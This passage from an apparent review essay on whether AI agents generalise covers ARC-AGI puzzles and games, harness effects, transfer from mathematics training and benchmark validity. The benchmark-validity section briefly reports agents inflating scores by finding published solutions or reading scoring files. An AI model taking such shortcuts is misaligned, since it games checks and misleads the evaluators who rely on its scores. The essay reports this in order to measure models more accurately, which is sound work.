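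In one puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that appeared least often and took the one with the second-smallest code number. This gave the right answer. Suppose the row has three colours coded 2, 5 and 8. The intended rule and Claude's rule both give 5. If the designers had numbered the same colours 5, 2 and 8, the right answer would be 2, but Claude's rule would still give 5, which is now the first colour. Claude's rule is a surface strategy because it relies on the designers' arbitrary numbering. Nobody could tell this from the score alone, as with the honeybees that passed number tests without counting.

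The table gives the results when the models could also run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids, puzzles as numbers | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, puzzles as images | Intended rules, puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

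People who saw the puzzles as images got 73% right, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. When given the puzzles as numbers, o3 did slightly better than people but used the intended rule less often.

With images, the scores instead understated how often the models recognised the rule. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could describe the change but not carry it out. Gemini produced the right grid in only 5.8% of the puzzles, although it recognised the rule in nearly a quarter of them.

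The comparison with people is loose. People saw colours rather than code numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would use the numbers if they had them. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, and they had no rules for people's incorrect answers. A model may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, but the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. When they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the overall rates were stable, but a model's rule for a given puzzle stayed in the same category across all three runs in only a little more than half of cases. The figures therefore describe tendencies of these 2025 models rather than fixed methods.

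An unintended rule could still be a good one, since a rule no person would think of could be general. The criticism is strongest for rules like Claude's, which would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

### Games without instructions

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how developers can prepare a model for a type of puzzle without seeing the test. A model invents puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles cover the possible ones so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test.

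The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not developers intended it. During a test, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC uses these codes, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the numbers. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, though it does not show how much they helped.

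In March 2026 the foundation released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The instructions to an AI model begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

The games require only very basic knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they let some tutorial levels be easier. They also regarded two games as too similar if a program that played both could be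 at most half as long as two separate programs.

Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that developers who train on the public games gain as little as possible.

### Scoring by actions

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then:

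level score = (h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. An agent that takes 20 scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the agent thinks between them. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. To limit costs, official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. An agent that finishes right at the limit gets 4%, and the agent that needs 100 actions would get nothing because the test would stop it at 50.

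According to *ARC-AGI-3*, squaring the ratio separates nearly human play from clumsy play more clearly than the ratio alone would. But it also makes low scores hard to interpret, because an agent that learns every game slowly can score the same as one that learns only some of them. An agent scores 25% if it finishes every level in twice the baseline number of actions, or if it matches the baseline in a quarter of the games and fails every level of the rest. The models also do not know that their actions are counted, so they have no particular reason to use fewer.

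As in Chollet's definition, the formula measures how much experience an agent needs, but it does not count computation. One run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $470 per game. The foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game completed.

The human baseline has changed once. At launch, it was the second-best result on each level among the roughly ten people who had tried the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced in April that it would become the median result. The old baseline partly measured luck, because in at least one level players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess could make the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Previously, a player who easily beat the baseline on every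 level but one still scored below 100% overall. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The median is also flawed because it includes only players who finished the level. In the public game sp80, only 2 of 12 players got to the end, so the baseline for the last level is based on two people. Across all the public games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. An agent that matches the baseline on every level therefore does much better than the average tester.

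### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results at launch on 25 March as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two newer models did no better in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that scores then rose very quickly.

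From September, ARC Prize tested models with two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores with both harnesses, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores for some later models.

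| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

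ARC Prize's list does not show which harness produced Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%, but the lower standard score implies that it was the adapter.

A model can do well on the older puzzles and still do poorly on the games. In November, a smaller model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

### How the spring models lost

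ARC Prize staff used AI coding tools to compare 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures.

The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern, which required turning the container the right way and then dipping it, and it scored zero.

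The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to break bricks. A slight visual resemblance could lead a model to waste moves testing another game's rules.

Finally, a model could win a level without learning how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while falsely believing that clicking teleported the character it controlled. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects. Opus kept to its theory, which became a rule that clicking on a target would fill it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the whole game.

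An observer who saw only the first level of ka59 would have thought Opus understood it. The second level tested transfer, because the true rule and the false one led to different results there. The game ar25 is a less clear example. Opus correctly worked out the mirrored movement in the first level and discovered a new feature of the second, but then invented rules about punching holes and never finished.

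ARC Prize concluded that Opus settled too readily on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect in ar25, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because its reasoning was not visible in the ordinary test, so the staff had to use a separate mode that prompted it to describe its reasoning.

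### Symbolic notes and fewer moves

GPT-6 Astra kept notes on each game in its own compact code. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, which it identified by colour number. Other notes recorded which cell operated which control, or the turn number and the player's position and direction. Opus 5 had already used algebraic notation in July, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

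When Astra could also run code, it built small programs for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added rules for combat, and then a model of the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Opus had no such check in ka59, where comparing predictions with results early on might have exposed the false theory.

With the provider adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it could solve. Systems that try moves more or less at random still do, but the strongest models now tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

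An agent could win the first levels of a game with a false theory like the one in ka59. But the later levels combine what the earlier ones teach, and Astra finished almost every level of the private games, so it must usually have had the rules roughly right. Its notes also look like a world model, since in them Astra describes how things are arranged and what each action will change. An experimenter could test whether Astra relies on the notes by altering one between moves and seeing whether its play changed accordingly, much as Beckmann and colleagues altered the taxi model's position signal.

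Written records of this kind also help weaker models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran a freely available model on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tested ideas about a game with short runs of actions, and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and those it had ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition for such agents. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so it is unclear how much the files contributed on their own.

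### One model, two scores

OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 frames.

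The researchers changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder private games, so the comparison does not show which model was better.

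Astra's results are more striking. At the same "high" reasoning setting, it scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively. At that setting, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, which suggests that much of the adapter's benefit came from keeping a better record of earlier play.

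A low score in the standard harness is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot learn the games. The harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, whereas the human testers remembered their own thoughts throughout. Losing this reasoning seems to meet both of Millière and Rathkopf's conditions for a hidden obstacle, because it clearly lowers performance and is separate from learning a game's rules.

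ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every model the same interface and all the information needed to win. The foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and on that view the test is partly a measure of note-taking. Note-taking is reasonable to test, but it is a different ability from learning the rules, and models differ in how good they are at each. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2, but it loses to Fable 5.2 in the standard harness.

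In the spring replays, GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as would be expected if its reasoning was lost after each move. A score of 0.43% therefore doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the model rather than the harness. But the harness doesn't explain everything, since scores in the standard harness rose from below 1% in May to 62.7% in September, and most of that rise must have come from better models.

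A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness that the foundation built with as much human knowledge of the public games as it could. It scored 95.3%, while a general-purpose agent harness with memory and code tools scored 5.2%. Chollet considers it fair to use settings that are available to any customer and that nobody developed for the test, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. He accepted that letting each company use its own settings makes comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

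Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three public games, and the foundation then tested it on the others. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. Since tr87 was not one of the three games, the harness apparently helped with at least one game its designers had not worked on. The foundation took the results as evidence that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games, but the bp35 result shows only that this harness did not help with all of them.

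### What winning the games supports

The autumn results are strong evidence that the best AI agents can learn the rules and goals of an unfamiliar game with less trial and error than most people need. ARC Prize calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. It took the same position at launch, before any model had done well.

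Results on these games may not carry over to work in an office or on the open web, mainly because of the kind of world the games present. The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one observation can be enough to learn what a key does. They also have a fixed set of actions and a definite way to win, and nothing changes while the player thinks. An agent working in an office or on the open web may get different results from the same action, may never learn whether it succeeded, and may have to decide which goals are worth pursuing. The agents also received each frame as text, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would learn from pictures.

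It is less certain how new the games were to the models. The private games were secret, but developers knew the format and could have trained models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a dispute about this in July. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 had improved much less on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on a particular kind of game, but his tests could not identify what Anthropic had used for training.

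Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weak result on one unusual game might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by a smaller amount. Both explanations could be partly right, since practice on many invented games might improve both a model's general method of exploring and its familiarity with the format. Telling them apart would require detailed results from many more games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 and from one another.

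According to Faisal, the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require an agent to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones.

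## How far skill in coding and mathematics carries over

Current AI agents are strongest at coding and mathematics. General-purpose models have solved famous open problems in mathematics and work as agents on long software projects. But developers can train models especially hard in these subjects because a program can check the answers, so the skill may not carry over much to other subjects.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

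Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman found that people's scores on very different mental tests were also positively correlated, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. A general factor is one number per test-taker that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores. In people it typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

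A general factor can appear even when skill in one subject does nothing for another. Take four imaginary models:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2024 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Scores in mathematics and law have a correlation of r = 0.92. With two tests on the same scale, the general factor's share of the variance is (1 + r)/2, which here is 96%. Yet in each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law, and subtracting each year's average from the scores changes the correlation to −1. The general factor comes entirely from the improvement between 2024 and 2026, which developers could have produced by working on the two subjects separately.

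Real scores also depend heavily on release date. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be between zero and about 33 percentage points. Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks found a drop from 90% to 77%. Removing the date trend may correct too much, since newer models may really have more general ability.

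Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, expected the dominant factor to largely reflect model size. According to Zhu, when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

The remaining correlations are substantial, and they extend beyond examination-style tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across six kinds of creative work in 83 models. But the correlations may have causes other than shared ability. Krakauer points out that models learn from much the same internet text, and that companies know the benchmarks and work to raise their scores. If a company spends more than its rivals on every subject, its models will tend to score higher in all of them, even compared with models released in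 the same month.

A general factor also doesn't measure how good models are at each subject. Halving every law score in the example would leave the correlation unchanged. Models could therefore have a strong general factor and still be far better at mathematics than at law.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

Researchers can test for transfer more directly by training a model on one subject and measuring its scores on others. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

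Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave this training to Qwen3-14B-Base, a freely available model, using only mathematics problems. Its score on a programming benchmark rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. They trained a second copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions instead. That copy also improved at mathematics, but its programming score fell to 21.9%, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. How a model learns mathematics therefore affects its other skills.

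How far the skill carries over also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives some of the models' scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
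| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on planning, common sense and tool use. Gemma gained only two points on this mathematics benchmark, so it had little improvement to carry over, but some of its other scores changed by much more.

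Some of these changes may not reflect a change in underlying ability. In one tool-use problem, Qwen made a single correct request for facts about axolotls before the mathematics training. After the training it still chose the right tool and made the same request, but then it simulated further conversation and repeated the request, so the test marked its answer wrong.

Measured gains can be just as misleading. Huan and colleagues recorded a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on the planning benchmark, but Cheng and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 54.3%. Most of the apparent 55-point gain therefore probably came from how Huan and colleagues tested the untrained model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) checked for this problem in mathematics by separating faulty reasoning from badly formatted answers. Reinforcement learning reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to about 20%,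 while formatting errors were rare throughout. Training on mathematics, with almost no programming problems, also raised a programming score by 24.4 points. But the error analysis covered only mathematics, so it does not prove that better reasoning produced the programming gain.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a small model whose final training used only logic-style puzzles. Given 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 36% of a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems, up from 16% before that training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compared training on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. All four improved mathematics, but skill at logic and puzzles barely improved with training on anything else. One possible reason is that these models' earlier training had included a great deal of mathematics, so many kinds of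 practice could help them use what they had learned.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after the mathematics training, and used another language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy missing from the earlier ones, and the untrained model might have used some of those strategies too if it had answered more times. On this account, training helps with tasks that need the strategies it favours and hurts on tasks that need others.

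On a 2024 mathematics examination, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 25. Training had made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On BoxNet, however, a task the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

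These experiments show that training in mathematics can improve other skills, but they do not show how much of a frontier agent's wider ability came from such training. The models are small and had already learned from text on a huge range of subjects before the experiments began. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that most evidence on the effect of reasoning techniques comes from a few domains.

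### How long a task agents can finish

Comparing an agent's skill in different kinds of work requires a common scale. The research organisation METR uses task length, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. On METR's software tasks, doubling the length typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

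METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its ordinary interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Many of these figures were rough because METR had to estimate how long people would take on some benchmarks that lacked this data.

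The gap in computer use has since narrowed. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* shows that in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks METR had used. People had completed about 72% of the original tasks. A harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI describes scores as low even for frontier models, because an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks average about 27 checkpoints. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would finish 25% of such tasks.

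It is hard to tell how far ahead software skill now is. METR considers its software measurements unreliable above 16 hours, because it has too few tasks of that length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the total at 228 tasks. Unlike much ordinary work, these tasks are also well specified and can be scored by a program. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so even a long time horizon on these tasks may not carry over to everyday software work.

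A much broader survey found smaller differences between kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from American jobs, and asked people with experience of each job to rate the results. The models' work was usable without changes 60% of the time, ranging from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the best models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks. The survey covered only tasks with a substantial written component where GPT-4 had judged that a language model could save time, so it overstates how well models would do across whole jobs.

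The choice of scale can make the same difference between two kinds of work look large or small. In the survey, success rates fell by only about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. At that rate, the 19-point gap between legal and repair work corresponds to a thousandfold difference in time horizon, but at the steeper rate typical of METR's software tasks, it corresponds to a factor of about 2.5. A ratio of time horizons is therefore a poor measure of unevenness unless researchers also know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

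Running a business has been harder for agents than the survey might suggest. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents manage a simulated company. The researchers told them to maximise cash over 50 days, and no model tested finished with more than it started with. Agents did worse and took far fewer turns per simulated day with Claude Code and Codex, which are harnesses built for software work, than with a minimal harness running the same model. The researchers suspect that those harnesses' software-oriented instructions were responsible.

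### Altered problems and memorised answers

A benchmark score can also overstate skill in mathematics or coding itself, because a model may have seen the problems and answers during training. Researchers can check for this by changing the names and numbers in a problem but keeping the method of solution. Suppose a model has memorised 30 of the 100 answers in a benchmark and can solve 60% of the problems without recalling the answers. It will score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72 on the original problems and about 60 on altered ones. The drop is only 12 points, although the model memorised 30 answers, because it could have solved 18 of those problems anyway.

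A drop in scores may also occur without any memorization if the change makes the problems harder, as shuffling the alphabet may have done with the letter-string analogies. Altering a problem is a fair check for memorization only if the new version is just as hard as the original for a solver who has not seen the original.

Examinations with new problems every year help to check whether a model has memorised the answers. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen scored 14.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 14.0% on the 2025 one before its mathematics training, and 33.1% and 25.2% afterwards. Memorised answers to the 2024 examination could not have produced the 11-point gain on the 2025 one. The later scores might differ because the 2024 problems had influenced the model's training, or because the 2025 examination suited its methods less well, but the gap is only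 two or three problems out of 30.

This kind of check can show that a model remembered the answers, but not whether its skill is narrow, since practice on thousands of similar problems would also raise its score on next year's paper. Proofs of open problems are stronger evidence because there was no answer for the model to memorise, but they are still evidence only about mathematics.

### Agreement with human judgment

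Models have improved more slowly at predicting how people judge everyday situations. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) introduced a system that puts psychology experiments into a common format, so that people and AI models can take them under closely matched conditions. The researchers used it to give 50 language models 258 experiments from 100 papers. Typical questions ask who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, or whether an action is morally permissible.

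The researchers measured agreement with R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and a model's. They estimated how consistent people are with one another by randomly splitting them into two groups.

| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Over the same two years, the models' scores on standard mathematics, coding and science benchmarks came close to the maximum. The comparison is loose, since R² and the percentage of correct answers are different scales. Comparing models by size and age avoids this problem. Among models whose developers publish their parameters, larger ones agreed better with people, but newer models of the same size showed no clear improvement on text or images. If recent advances in coding and mathematics had carried over strongly to everyday judgment,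 the newer models should have done better.

R² measures how closely a model's answers track people's answers, not whether they are correct. If most people misjudge a probability, a model that calculates it correctly will have a lower R². R² can also be high when the model's answers differ from people's. If people rate three actions 20, 40 and 60 and a model rates them 40, 60 and 80, R² is a perfect 1. Many of the questions about blame and morality have no agreed correct answer.

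Wu and colleagues considered whether the models disagreed with people because the models reasoned better. Only 11 of the experiments had published accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures provide no evidence that better reasoning explains the disagreement, but 11 experiments are too few to draw a conclusion about the other 247.

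To check whether models might have memorised the studies, the team also asked them to name the paper each experiment came from. Gemini named 29 of 175 correctly, and its agreement with people was not detectably better on experiments whose titles it recalled more accurately. This is a crude check, because a model could have learned a study's results without remembering its title.

Wu and colleagues suggest that everyday judgment has lagged because training works best where answers are easy to verify. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code millions of times, but it cannot check a judgment about how much blame someone deserves in the same way.

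### Broad ability or many separate skills

METR describes AI abilities as "jagged", meaning uneven compared with people's. This unevenness is compatible with two views of what current models have learned, which lead to different predictions. The models may have broad ability that is stronger in some subjects than in others, or they may have so many separately trained skills that together these look like general ability.

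| Situation | If ability is uneven but broad | If skills are separately trained |
|---|---|---|
| Work that no developer has trained a model to do | Fair success from the start | Little success until training begins |
| More training in mathematics | Gains in many other subjects | Few gains elsewhere, except where the same methods apply |
| Models with equal training effort in each subject | Scores in different subjects still rise and fall together | Scores in different subjects are largely unrelated |

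The job survey supports the view that ability is broad. Developers probably had not trained models specifically for most of its 6,000 tasks, yet the models did usable work about half the time or more in every family of jobs. The gains in olympiad mathematics after training on puzzles also support this view, as does the success of the latest agents on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although developers may have trained on similar games. The view that skills are separate better explains why performance on logic and puzzles hardly changed after training on other subjects, and why mathematics training improved Qwen's planning but not Gemma's. Rapid progress in computer use fits either view, because it could have come from better models in general or from training specifically on computer use.

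The most plausible account is that models gain broad but moderate ability from training on text about almost everything, and reach their highest levels on tasks where developers can reliably check their work during training. If so, an agent's skill in coding is a reason to expect some ability at unfamiliar office work, but a poor guide to how much.

A single general-purpose model can prove theorems, repair software and draft a usable legal document. Even if it learned each of these skills separately, it can combine them in one task, for example by writing a program to test a mathematical conjecture. No insect has anything like this breadth. A desert ant's excellent path integration helps it only to find its way. Bees can learn relations between shapes and move a ball to reach food, but researchers needed carefully arranged experiments to reveal each of these abilities.

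Breadth does not prove efficient learning in Chollet's sense, because a model may have needed enormous amounts of practice for each skill. Comparing models with equal training effort in every subject would help settle the question, but developers rarely disclose how much training they devote to each subject.

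## Designing agent evaluations that separate skill from transfer

Developers rarely disclose how much practice a model has had, so evaluators need tests on which a model with only practised skill would score differently from one with wider ability. Most studies do not include such tests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that almost all reports of benchmark performance give only accuracy, without checking whether the system gives the same answers when retested, copes with variations, or reaches its answers by the expected method.

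### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These figures are approximate because experts who reviewed the same article agreed only moderately.

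Bean and colleagues also warn about unrepresentative tasks. A mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model would do with larger numbers.

Individual tasks can also be faulty. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent checked 3,337 tasks from 23 agent benchmarks and reported a major flaw in 20.6% of the tasks. Some of these reports may be false alarms, but in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the creators of one benchmark confirmed 12 defects that an automated audit had found.

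Faults in a benchmark can raise or lower scores. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks and found that shortcuts, such as finding a published solution or reading the scoring files, had substantially inflated some scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examines 150 recorded failures to separate real ones from scoring errors and broken tasks. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of both successful and failed runs before interpreting a score.

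### Rival explanations and what they predict

Evaluators should first write down the claimed ability, the conditions it is supposed to cover, and the other ways a system could get the same results. They can then look for conditions in which the claimed ability and these alternatives would lead to different behaviour.

Mitchell's essay describes Clever Hans, a horse that German experts concluded in 1904 could do arithmetic, because he tapped out correct answers even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then used questioners who did not know the answer, or whose faces the horse could not see. A horse that could add would still have answered correctly, but Hans failed. He had been watching the questioner's face for a sign to stop tapping, and testing him on more sums would not have revealed this if he could still see the faces of questioners who knew the answers.

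One round of controls may not be enough. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third puppet push it down, and nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers ruled out several simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. One of the original researchers replied that the new puppet shows had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such exchanges essential to science and regrets how rare they are in AI research.

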